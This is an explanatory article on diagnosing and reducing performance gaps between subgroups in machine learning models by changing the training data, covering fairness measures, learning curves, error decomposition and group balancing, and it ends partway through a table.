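# Changing training data to explain and repair performance gaps between groups

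## Performance gaps between groups and how changing the training data can explain them

A machine learning model often works better for some groups of people, or some kinds of input, than for others. A speech recogniser may make more errors with one group of speakers than another, and a diagnostic model may do well on younger patients and badly on older ones. One way to find out why is to change the training data, retrain the model in the same way, and measure how the results change for each group. If adding data from more older patients shrinks the gap between older and younger patients, a shortage of such data was probably partly responsible; otherwise, the cause probably lies elsewhere.

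The training set is the collection of examples, with known answers, from which a model learns. The test set is a separate collection that developers hold back to measure how well the model learned. A subgroup is a part of the population or test data that shares an attribute such as sex, hospital or image type. A performance gap is the difference between subgroups in a chosen performance measure.

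The choice of measure can reverse the gap. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy, the share of correct answers, was higher for white patients (0.87) than for Black patients (0.83). But its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model identifies, was lower for white patients (0.43) than for Black patients (0.60). So the model misses more disease among white patients and raises more false alarms among Black patients, and which error is worse depends on how the hospital uses the result.

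The same researchers also let a clustering algorithm sort the images into 15 subgroups, without using any demographic labels. Accuracy across these ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, a much wider spread than sex, age or race had shown. Part of it is arithmetic. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the condition, ran from 8% to 61%, and accuracy depends on it:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

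Specificity is the share of healthy people the model correctly identifies as healthy. Over the whole test set, the model had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94. If both were the same in every subgroup, accuracy would be 0.90 at the lowest base rate and 0.65 at the highest. Differences in base rates alone could therefore produce most of the observed range in accuracy.

The model performed differently across the subgroups. In one, which included many men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 0.89 but sensitivity was only 0.10, so the model missed about nine in ten of the enlarged hearts. In another, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02, because the model classified nearly everyone as ill. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that base rates cannot fully explain the differences, which seems right, but the extreme values should be interpreted with some care. The clustering used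 the model's own predictions as one of its inputs, and a cluster of images that the model scores highly will have high sensitivity and low specificity almost by construction.

### Measures of fairness, and why some gaps will not close

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it is least accurate. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard example. Its Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. A conventionally trained network classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but 60.0% in its worst group.

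Another measure, statistical parity (also known as demographic parity), requires the model to give a positive answer at the same rate in every group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) argued that this is not enough, since a model can satisfy it while picking the wrong people from one group. Hardt, Price and Srebro added in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups. They proposed equal opportunity instead, which requires equal sensitivity, meaning that people whose true answer is positive should get a positive prediction equally often in every group. The X-ray model fails this test because its sensitivity differs by 17 percentage points between Black and white patients.

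A model is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Calibration and equal error rates are generally incompatible. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be calibrated within groups, and also have the same average for positives in both groups and for negatives in both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for tools that predict reoffending.

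A performance gap can also arise without any fault in the data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies the best possible predictor, the one a developer would get from unlimited, representative data. It considers six ways in which groups can differ, for example in their inputs, their base rates, or how the inputs relate to the outcome. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of the six. Some gaps would therefore remain however much data of the same kind was added, and measuring a gap does not show whether it is one of them.

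### The effect of a data intervention

A data intervention is a deliberate change to the training set, with the learning algorithm held fixed. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied intensive care records, changing only the training records for each type of model. They compared the accuracy for each ethnic group with that of a baseline model trained on 1,000 patients from the target hospital.

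Write D for the original training set and D′ for the changed one. The intervention effect for group g is then:

effect on g = (performance on g after training on D′) − (performance on g after training on D)

Both terms are averages over random seeds, and the test set stays the same. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

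The averaging matters because fairness measures vary from one training run to the next. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) traces most of this variation to the reshuffling of the training data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech model, differing only in seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, results varied 2.7 times as widely across runs as the error bar from a single run would suggest. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, define the gap as an average over training sets too, since a different sample of patients would also have produced a somewhat different model.

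In a made-up example, a model predicts complications at two hospitals, and the developers add 500 patients from hospital B to its training set.

| Accuracy | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, original data | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Hospital A, changed data | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Hospital B, original data | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hospital B, changed data | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

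The effect is −0.01 for hospital A and +0.05 for hospital B, which narrows the gap from 0.11 to 0.05. With seed 2 alone, the new patients would have appeared to make hospital B slightly worse off.

Suppose the developers instead delete half of hospital A's records, and accuracy there drops to 0.83 while hospital B stays at 0.79. The gap shrinks to 0.04, but accuracy improves at neither hospital. Developers therefore need to report the effect on each group as well as on the gap.

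Retraining a model for every change of interest takes a lot of compute, so some researchers use influence functions or datamodels to estimate how the model would behave if it were trained on different examples. Feature attribution is a different kind of explanation that attributes a model's output or errors to input features such as age or blood pressure.

### What may be wrong with the data, and how to probe it

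Chen and colleagues split each group's expected error into variance, noise and bias. Variance comes from the luck of which examples landed in the training set. Noise is what the recorded variables leave unpredictable even for the best model. Bias arises when the type of model is too rigid to fit the group, and there the remedy is usually a different model. The other two point to the data, and later work adds more suspects:

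- Too few examples. A small group tends to have high variance. The probe is to add examples from the same population, or to withhold some and see how fast performance falls.
- An unhelpful mix. A model that fits the whole training set may serve the majority at a minority's expense. Here the probe keeps the total size fixed and varies the subgroup allocation, the share of the training set that comes from each group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that allocation is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others, so nobody should assume that balancing will help.
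- Wrong labels. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), on medical imaging, describes datasets in which annotators apply different criteria to different groups, or in which automatic labelling works better for some groups than for others. Researchers can correct the labels, or corrupt them on purpose, and retrain. The test labels need checking as well, because a model that reproduces a labelling error will look accurate on a test set that contains the same error.
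- Missing variables. The recorded variables may predict the outcome well in one group and poorly in another. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their expected errors without new information or a departure from the best achievable predictions. The probe is a new column in the data; new rows will not help.
- Spurious correlations. These are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but fail for some subgroups. In Waterbirds only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land, so a network can get a long way by looking at the background. Researchers can remove examples that carry the link or add examples that break it.
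- Mismatched sources. Records from another hospital may follow different patterns from those where the model will work. Adding or withholding whole sources tests this. At one hospital in the study by Tan and colleagues, extra data from any source raised accuracy for white and Black patients and lowered it almost throughout for patients recorded as "Other".

These probes overlap. Adding 500 minority patients changes both the size of the training set and its mix of groups, and it also changes the source of the data if the patients come from elsewhere. Replacing 500 majority patients with 500 minority patients keeps the size fixed, which isolates the mix a little better, although the number of minority examples still rises.

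Researchers can seldom distinguish these causes by looking at the gap alone. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, examined claims that medical imaging models miss more disease in some patient groups. They found at least three plausible causes in the same data: differences in who the patients were, in how common each disease was, and in how doctors had labelled it. The first two leave the relation between the image and the patient's disease intact, but biased labelling corrupts it, so the repairs differ. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues more generally that opposing causal explanations can fit any given dataset equally well. Changing the training data provides evidence that the original dataset could not, but only about how the model responds to its data. Finding out how the data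 came to be that way usually requires outside knowledge of the clinic or the labelling process.

### Changing the model instead

Many fairness methods leave the training data unchanged. Some change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average loss over all examples with the loss of the group with the highest loss. With a strong penalty on large network weights, it reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty and the same photographs. Other methods, known as post-processing, adjust the outputs of a finished model. Hardt and colleagues, for instance, choose a separate decision threshold for each group.

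Such a repair shows that the gap was avoidable with the data at hand, but it is much weaker evidence about what in the data caused the gap. Bissoto and colleagues noticed that one of the subgroups on which their model performed poorly contained many patients with pacemakers, and they used membership of that subgroup to train a new model with group DRO. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so chance could account for much of the gain. Even if the whole gain is real, we can't tell from it whether the original model had seen too few pacemaker patients or too few healthy patients with pacemakers.

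Reweighting examples can fall under either kind of intervention. Giving an example double weight in the loss amounts to including it twice in the training set, so fixed weights count as a data intervention. Group DRO, however, adjusts its weights during training based on the model's performance, so it counts as a change to the algorithm.

### Which data interventions researchers have tried

Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 79 papers on data and fairness, of which 38 were surveys and 41 were primary studies of data-level methods. They sorted the primary studies by the kind of change, and one study can count in several rows:

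| Change to the data | Primary studies |
|---|---|
| Remove or play down harmful or low-quality examples | 23 |
| Sample or weight relevant examples more heavily | 20 |
| Generate synthetic examples to cover sparse cases | 20 |
| Repair the recorded features | 16 |
| Correct the labels | 13 |
| Remove uninformative features or proxies for group membership | 7 |
| Collect new examples | 5 |
| Collect new features and labels | 1 |

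Thirty-five of the 41 studies rework existing data, six deal with collecting more, and none does both. These counts don't measure how well the methods work. The search relied on the words "fair" and "data", so it may have missed studies that used terms like "robustness" or "subgroups" instead.

Combining several changes to the training data can shrink a performance gap without explaining it. Seventeen of the 35 reworking studies cover both removing bad examples and boosting useful ones, and only ten use a single kind of change. When a method does both at once and the gap shrinks, researchers cannot tell how much each change contributed unless they also test them separately. Deck and colleagues also note that case studies usually train on all the available data, so researchers cannot learn whether additional data would have made a difference unless they withhold some or acquire more.

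## Changing how much data there is

Withholding some data is the cheapest way to learn whether a group's results suffer from having too little. Developers train a model on larger and larger parts of their records and measure how fast each group's error falls. Chen and colleagues built a diagnosis around this test in 2018. They split each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance, because more data of the same kind reliably reduces only the variance.

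### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine training one algorithm on many random training sets of the same size and asking each resulting model about the same patient. The main prediction is the average of their answers, or the majority vote if the answer is yes or no. The optimal prediction is the one that somebody who knew the true probabilities would make from the same recorded variables. Chen and colleagues define the parts of the error in these terms:

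- Noise is the error of the optimal prediction, also known as the Bayes error. The remedy is to measure new variables.
- Bias is the loss from using the main prediction in place of the optimal one. A straight line has high bias where the true relationship is curved, and it may fit the range where one group lies much better than the range of another. The remedy is a different class of model.
- Variance is the average loss from using a single model's prediction in place of the main one. Besides a small group, varied examples and a flexible model can raise it. The remedy is more examples.

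For group A, the expected error is then:

error(A) = noise(A) + bias(A) + variance(A)

The gap between groups A and B is the absolute value of a sum of differences:

gap = |(noise(A) − noise(B)) + (bias(A) − bias(B)) + (variance(A) − variance(B))|

Differences between groups can offset each other. A group with unpredictable outcomes and plenty of data may have the same error as a group with predictable outcomes and little data. Collecting more data for both would then create a gap between them.

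For squared error, the sum holds exactly as written. For the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, noise and variance are multiplied by weights, because a model that departs from the optimal answer is sometimes right by chance. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain record die. The optimal prediction is survival, with an error of 0.30. If 80% of the trained models predict survival and 20% predict death, the expected error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Bias is zero, since the majority vote is optimal, and variance is 0.20, which leaves 0.18 for the noise term. That term would rise to 0.30 if all the models predicted survival, so for this measure it partly depends on the algorithm. A simpler split of the 0.38 is 0.30 of unavoidable error and 0.08 of avoidable error.

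### Why unequal noise rules out a zero gap

The proof that no model can equalise errors across groups with unequal noise, short of new information or worse predictions, takes only a few lines. Setting the gap to zero and rearranging gives:

(bias(A) + variance(A)) − (bias(B) + variance(B)) = noise(B) − noise(A)

The optimal predictor has no bias or variance, so the left side is zero. If the noise differs between groups, the right side is not zero, and the optimal predictor must have a gap. Any model without a gap therefore has some bias or variance. For example, if the lowest achievable error is 10% in group A and 15% in group B, a model with equal errors must be wrong at least 15% of the time in group A. Adding new variables can avoid this tradeoff because it changes the noise.

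The result also applies to false negative rates, where noise means the false negative rate of the most accurate classifier. A developer can equalise these rates by moving the decision thresholds, but this lowers overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that accepting lower accuracy makes sense only when the model is already close to optimal and nobody can measure further variables. That is partly a value judgement, since someone who cares more about equal error than total error could accept lower accuracy sooner.

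### The learning-curve test

To run the test, developers set aside a test set, draw random training subsets of increasing size, retrain on each and record every group's error. They repeat this with fresh draws (Chen and colleagues ran 50 trials) and fit a curve to each group's average errors:

error(n) = a · n^(−b) + d

Here n is the number of training examples, a describes how much error the shortage of data causes, b describes how quickly that error shrinks as n grows, and d is the floor, or the error that would remain with unlimited data. The floor includes both noise and any bias that remains however much data is added. Developers can therefore tell from a flat curve that more of the same data will not help, but they cannot tell whether they need new variables or a new model.

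In a made-up example, group A's error is 0.10 + 1.0/√n and group B's is 0.15 + 1.5/√n, where n is the number of examples from that group. Group A has 10,000 examples, so its error is 0.11. Group B starts with 100 examples.

| Examples from group B | Error in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.225 | 0.115 |
| 2,500 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.165 | 0.055 |

The difference between the floors accounts for 0.05 of the original 0.19 gap, and group B's greater shortage of data accounts for the other 0.14. The first 2,400 additional examples remove 0.12 of the gap, and the next 7,500 remove only 0.015. With unlimited data for both groups, the gap would settle at 0.05. If group B's data alone grew without limit, the gap would fall to 0.04, but only because group A would still have 0.01 of avoidable error.

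The example assumes that each group learns only from its own examples. A model trained on all groups also learns about one group from the others, which is why some later formulas include each group's share of the training set. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, training a separate model for each group raised the error for both groups.

A shrinking gap can also reopen. Two curves of this form can cross twice. For example, 100/n² + 1 and 50/n cross at about n = 2 and n = 48. Someone who stopped at 48 examples would see almost no gap, but with more data the gap would grow towards 1.

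### Three case studies from 2018

Chen and colleagues first predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using 32,561 census records from the Adult dataset. Their random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, did not receive the person's sex as an input. It missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women (false negatives), and it wrongly classed 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women as high earners (false positives). Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the false-negative gap by 40%. Based on the fitted curves, unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the false-negative gap from 6 to about 4 percentage points and leave the false-positive gap at about 8. Even the 6-point gap is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for men and women overlap.

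They then looked for places where a missing variable might matter. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, 12% of the sample, the false negative rate was 0.412 for women and 0.157 for men. In all other occupations it was 0.543 for women and 0.461 for men. They suggest that the recorded variables may explain male managers' salaries better than female managers'. If so, finer job categories could help, but they did not test this by adding such categories and retraining. A lower share of high earners among female managers could produce a similar pattern, since models tend to miss positives where positives are rare.

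The intensive care study used logistic regression on word frequencies in clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 adult patients in Boston would die in hospital. A group's size did not determine the model's error for that group. Hispanic patients had the lowest error despite making up only 3% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients. Patients recorded as "Other" had the highest error. Death rates alone do not explain the pattern either, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different errors.

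Chen and colleagues used an algorithm that finds topics in text to pick out the patients with cancer, for whom the error ranged from 0.12 in the Hispanic group to 0.30 in the "Other" group. Larger training sets did not reduce the error for every group of these patients, so the researchers recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead of more patients. The evidence for this is thin because the whole dataset contains only 832 Hispanic patients, presumably few of them with cancer, and logistic regression on word counts is rigid enough that the model's bias could also have kept the error from falling.

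In the last study, Chen and colleagues predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of which were about books by women. A random forest's mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggested that more reviews of women's books might close the gap entirely. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939, increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to all 1,939, and trained a linear regression each time. The error for women's books fell until it was far below the error for men's.

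The amount of data clearly mattered, but groups with equal amounts of data still had different errors. The floors are also hard to believe, because a squared error of 0.0011 corresponds to a typical error of 0.03 stars, and readers who write similar reviews surely differ in their ratings by more than that.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The floor is the hardest part of the curve to estimate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the part of the error that shrinks with more data dominates at the sample sizes people can usually obtain. Newer studies of learning curves show how large this problem is, although they do not separate groups. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 students fitted 1,648 curves of this form on 18 datasets. The formula explained more than 80% of the variation in error for 78% of the curves, so it describes most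 of them reasonably well within the range of the data.

The floors were less stable. On the Adult data, Ding reports floors from 0.079 for boosted trees to 0.102 for a support vector machine, where error means the chance of ranking a random low earner above a random high earner. The noise is the same for every model, so the spread must come from bias or from poor fits. On a diabetes dataset of 768 patients, three types of model had a fitted floor of zero, which implausibly implies that eight measurements are enough to determine who has diabetes. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, a linear model was estimated to need 2.8 billion examples to reach an error of 0.15, which Ding reasonably interprets as unattainable. Developers would often be estimating floors for minority groups from similarly small datasets, since these groups often have hundreds of examples rather than tens of thousands.

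Some learning curves do not have this shape. For *LCDB 1.1* (2025), Yan, Mohr and Viering trained about two dozen types of model on 72 tabular datasets at closely spaced sample sizes. About 14% of the curves failed to fall steadily with diminishing returns, and in 11% the error rose significantly at some point as data increased. The fitted formula described such curves far worse. Small neural networks had irregular curves 28% of the time, compared with 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, which is no more than the statistical test might flag by chance. The 2018 case studies therefore used relatively safe models, and applying their method to a neural network needs more care. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also says that extrapolation from pilot data varies in accuracy and works better when researchers add similar data from other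 sources.

### Estimating the shortage of data directly

Medical statisticians have tried to avoid estimating the floor by calculating how uncertain each group's predictions will be at a given sample size. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, start from a plausible logistic regression and calculate how much its coefficients would vary between random samples. That variance is proportional to 1/n. For one of their examples, a model that predicts acute kidney injury, earlier rules that guard against problems in the population as a whole require at least 511 patients. Even with 795 patients, the 95% uncertainty interval around an individual's risk would be 0.35 wide on average for Asian patients, compared with 0.13 for white patients. An interval of 0.35, such as one from 7% to 42%, is of little use to a doctor.

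Interval widths shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size. Giving Asian patients the same precision as white patients would therefore take about seven times as many patients with the same ethnic mix, and probably far fewer if most of the new patients were Asian. The calculation assumes the regression is correct, so it covers only variance and cannot detect bias.

In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to any learning algorithm. They define model degradation as the developed model's performance minus that of a model trained on unlimited data with the same variables. To estimate it, they simulate thousands of training sets of a given size from an assumed reference model, train a model on each, and compare the results with the reference. Noise affects both performances, so the subtraction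 largely removes it. In the made-up example above, the shortage of data adds 0.01 to the error in group A and 0.15 in group B, so more data for both groups could remove 0.14 of the gap. The method's weakness is that developers have to build the reference model by assuming the relationships they want to learn, which they usually know least well for small groups.

### Measuring the noise

Chen and colleagues also estimated noise without learning curves. On the income data, all their methods gave a higher upper limit for men than for women, but the estimates varied widely. A nearest-neighbour method, based on how often similar people have different incomes, put the noise between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. A method based on the overlap between the two income classes put it at no more than 0.040 for men, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Another method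 gave 0.13 for women, although always predicting "under $50,000" would be wrong for only about 10% of them.

A newer method needs no input features. It uses a soft label for each example, which is the probability c that the example's true answer is positive. The optimal prediction is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller, and the average of these over a group is that group's noise. For three patients with risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the noise is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.23. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses soft labels and group membership to estimate the lowest possible error for each permitted gap between groups in sensitivity or in the rate of positive answers. This gives an estimate of how much accuracy even the best model would have to lose to make the groups equal. The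 probabilities are hard to obtain. For the Adult data they came from a logistic regression, so that model's faults carry over into the estimate. If the model is overconfident, for example, the noise looks too small.

An older method, *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022), looks for individual cases whose correct answer the recorded variables cannot determine. It saves copies of a model at several stages of training and records the probability p that each copy assigns to an example's correct answer. It then estimates the noise as the average of p(1 − p) across the copies. If every copy assigns 0.5 to a patient's correct answer, the estimate reaches its maximum of 0.25. A measure of disagreement between the copies would be zero for the same patient and miss the ambiguity.

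The method then labels an example easy if the model confidently gets it right, hard if the model confidently gets it wrong (such as a patient who unexpectedly survives), and ambiguous otherwise. Seedat and colleagues take ambiguous examples as a sign that the variables are insufficient, and they rate a new variable by how much it lowers the noise estimate.

Developers investigating a gap could compare the share of ambiguous cases between groups, then add a variable and see which group improves more. The overall share means little, because the sorting rule labels an example ambiguous if its noise estimate is at or above the median, which is always true of at least half the examples. A model too rigid to fit a group may also give predictions near 0.5 for that group, so bias can be mistaken for noise here too.

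### When more data is not the same data

All these calculations assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones and that this distribution covers the people the model will serve. If it does not cover them, a flat learning curve can be misleading. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some uncertainty is not noise and yet remains no matter how much data comes from the same source. Suppose a training set comes from a clinic that never admits patients over 80, and an unknown factor affects only such patients. A million more records from the clinic would reveal nothing about that factor, while a few records from elsewhere might reveal it. A flat curve can also mislead when the relevant patients are merely rare. If they make up one record in 10,000, the first few thousand records bring almost no improvement, and developers could easily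 mistake the flat start of the curve for its floor.

Adding data from a different source can also make a model less accurate for the people it serves. *QTcNet* (2025) describes a model that estimates an interval of the heartbeat from electrocardiograms, and reports a separate learning curve for each test dataset. As recordings from one source came to dominate the growing training set, the error kept falling only on that source's test data, and the average error on expert-annotated recordings began to rise. The developers settled on 60,150 recordings from each of two sources. Tan and colleagues likewise link the effects of adding other hospitals' records to shifts in the data.

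## Changing the share of each group in the data

To study the mix of a training set separately from its size, researchers fix the total number of examples and vary one group's share. They train a model at each share and plot each group's performance against it. The total cannot exceed the number of examples from the smallest group, because that group has to supply the whole training set when its share is 100%.

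With two groups, each example added from one replaces an example from the other. The slope of a group's curve therefore measures how much more the group gains from one of its own examples than from one of the other group's. If the curve is flat, both kinds are equally useful to the group, and more data of either kind might still help.

A model may do worse on a group that makes up a small share of the data because the group has too few examples, or because examples from other groups interfere. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested these two explanations for language models in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on text in 30 languages and varied the share of English. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the average loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until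 English made up about 40% of the text, then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, those languages were largely unaffected even at 60% English. The harm in the first experiment therefore came from having too little text in the other languages. These results are averages, so they could hide harm to a small language.

A group's share of the data a model trains on can differ from the share researchers chose. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a training process that discards 30% to 44% of the sampled text while packing it into sequences. How much each language loses depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Chinese ended up with up to 38% more than its intended share, and Tamil with up to 41% less.

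### A power law for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied each group's share of the training data in five datasets: pictures of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with more and less education, and the incomes of women and men. Over the middle range of shares, the average loss for the whole population hardly changed, while the loss for each group could change considerably. At the extremes, the average loss could also rise, for example when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than 20% of the skin images.

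Rolf and colleagues summarise such results with a formula for each group g:

loss(g) ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The first term is the part of the loss that only examples from the group reduce, the second is the part that any example reduces, and δ is the loss that remains however much data is added. Without the second term, the formula is the learning curve that Chen and colleagues fitted. When the total is fixed, the second term is constant, and only the first depends on how the examples are divided among groups.

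In a simple case, two groups follow the same linear relationship, but one group's outcomes are higher by a constant amount. Data from both groups helps to estimate the shared relationship, while only a group's own data helps to estimate its constant.

If p is the same for all groups, the allocation that minimises the average loss over the population is:

share of g ∝ (γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, σ is the same for both groups, and p = 1. The best shares are then proportional to √0.1 and √0.9, a ratio of 1 to 3, so the minority should supply 25% of the training set. Each group's data has diminishing returns, and at a 10% share an extra minority example reduces the average loss by more than an extra majority example does. Under these assumptions, even a developer who cares only about the average should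 over-represent small groups.

The formula follows the broad trends in the data, but its fitted values are unreliable. For fantasy reviews, the estimated floor was nearly zero with a standard deviation of 0.72; for history reviews it was 0.41. Rolf and colleagues also tested whether a pilot sample could guide data collection. They drew 2,500 reviews of each genre, fitted the formula, and calculated which split would minimise the loss for the worse-served genre. Over ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. The recommended splits beat both equal shares and population shares on average, but a developer with only one pilot sample would have little reason to trust its recommendation.

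Extra data can hurt performance, which the formula also doesn't account for. Of the 16,965 skin images used for training, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out, the model ranked malignant lesions above benign ones more accurately in images from the other studies. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

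A later formula for language models allows for differences between the other groups. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and fitted a law in which a token from another language counts as some fraction of a token from the target language. The law explained 70% of the variation in loss when its only data term was text in the target language, and 98% when they added a term for all other text. But on mixtures the law had not been fitted to, the second term raised the figure only from 64% to 66%. Giving three of the other languages their own weights raised it to 82%. Knowing which other groups are in a new mix therefore helps to predict its effect on a given group.

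### Balancing the groups

Many developers give every group the same share of the data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) made an influential case for this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They defined each group by a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds on land. They discarded examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, and compared the result with more elaborate methods such as group DRO.

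Besides Waterbirds, they used celebrity photographs (is the person blond?), online comments (is the comment toxic?) and pairs of sentences (does the second contradict the first?). Each dataset contains a spurious correlation. Few of the men in the photographs are blond, for example, and sentences with words like "never" are more often contradictions. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

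| Training | Waterbirds | Faces | Comments | Sentence pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all data | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Equal labels | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| Equal groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO, all data | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 photographs, so the balanced training set contained 224 of the original 4,795. Discarding 95% of the data would normally make a model worse, so the gain is good evidence that the mix was causing errors. In the balanced set, half of the waterbirds are over land, so the background no longer predicts the label. Equalising only the labels leaves much of the link between background and label in place, and it lowered the average.

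Balancing helped only a little on the sentence pairs. It kept about 9,000 of the 206,000 pairs and gained 1.3 percentage points, while group DRO used all the data and gained 10.4. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the correlation with negation words affects too few sentences for removing it to make up for the lost examples.

Ordinary training also did far better on Waterbirds here than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, probably because Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and by 10.4 for balanced groups. Developers who compare a balanced model with an unbalanced one therefore need to choose settings for both in the same way, or they may credit the data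 with an improvement that came from the choice of settings.

Developers can also keep all the data and sample the small groups more often. This did almost as well, with an average of 78.4%, but it depended on stopping training early or penalising large weights. Without either, it lost 12 points, while discarding examples lost only 1.5. A network that trains for long enough can fit every example however often each one appears, so sampling some more often has less and less effect.

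### Which groups respond to their share

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* uses many more attributes to test the idea behind balancing. The researchers first trained a model on a random part of a dataset. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. For each of the 11 shares, they averaged nine runs, from three starting models and three random splits of the data. The tasks were to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, malignant lesions in skin images, and toxic comments.

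For each attribute, they fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy as a function of its share of the data, then averaged the two slopes. A slope of 0.10 means a group's accuracy is about 10 points higher when it supplies all the data than when it supplies none. They had tried the formula from Rolf and colleagues and found it too unstable. For one group, the estimate of τ was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746.

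The slopes ranged from about zero to 0.13 (0.14 in the paper's text). A selection:

| Data | Attribute | Slope, whole model fine-tuned | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Skin images | Place on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
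| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.003 | −0.002 |

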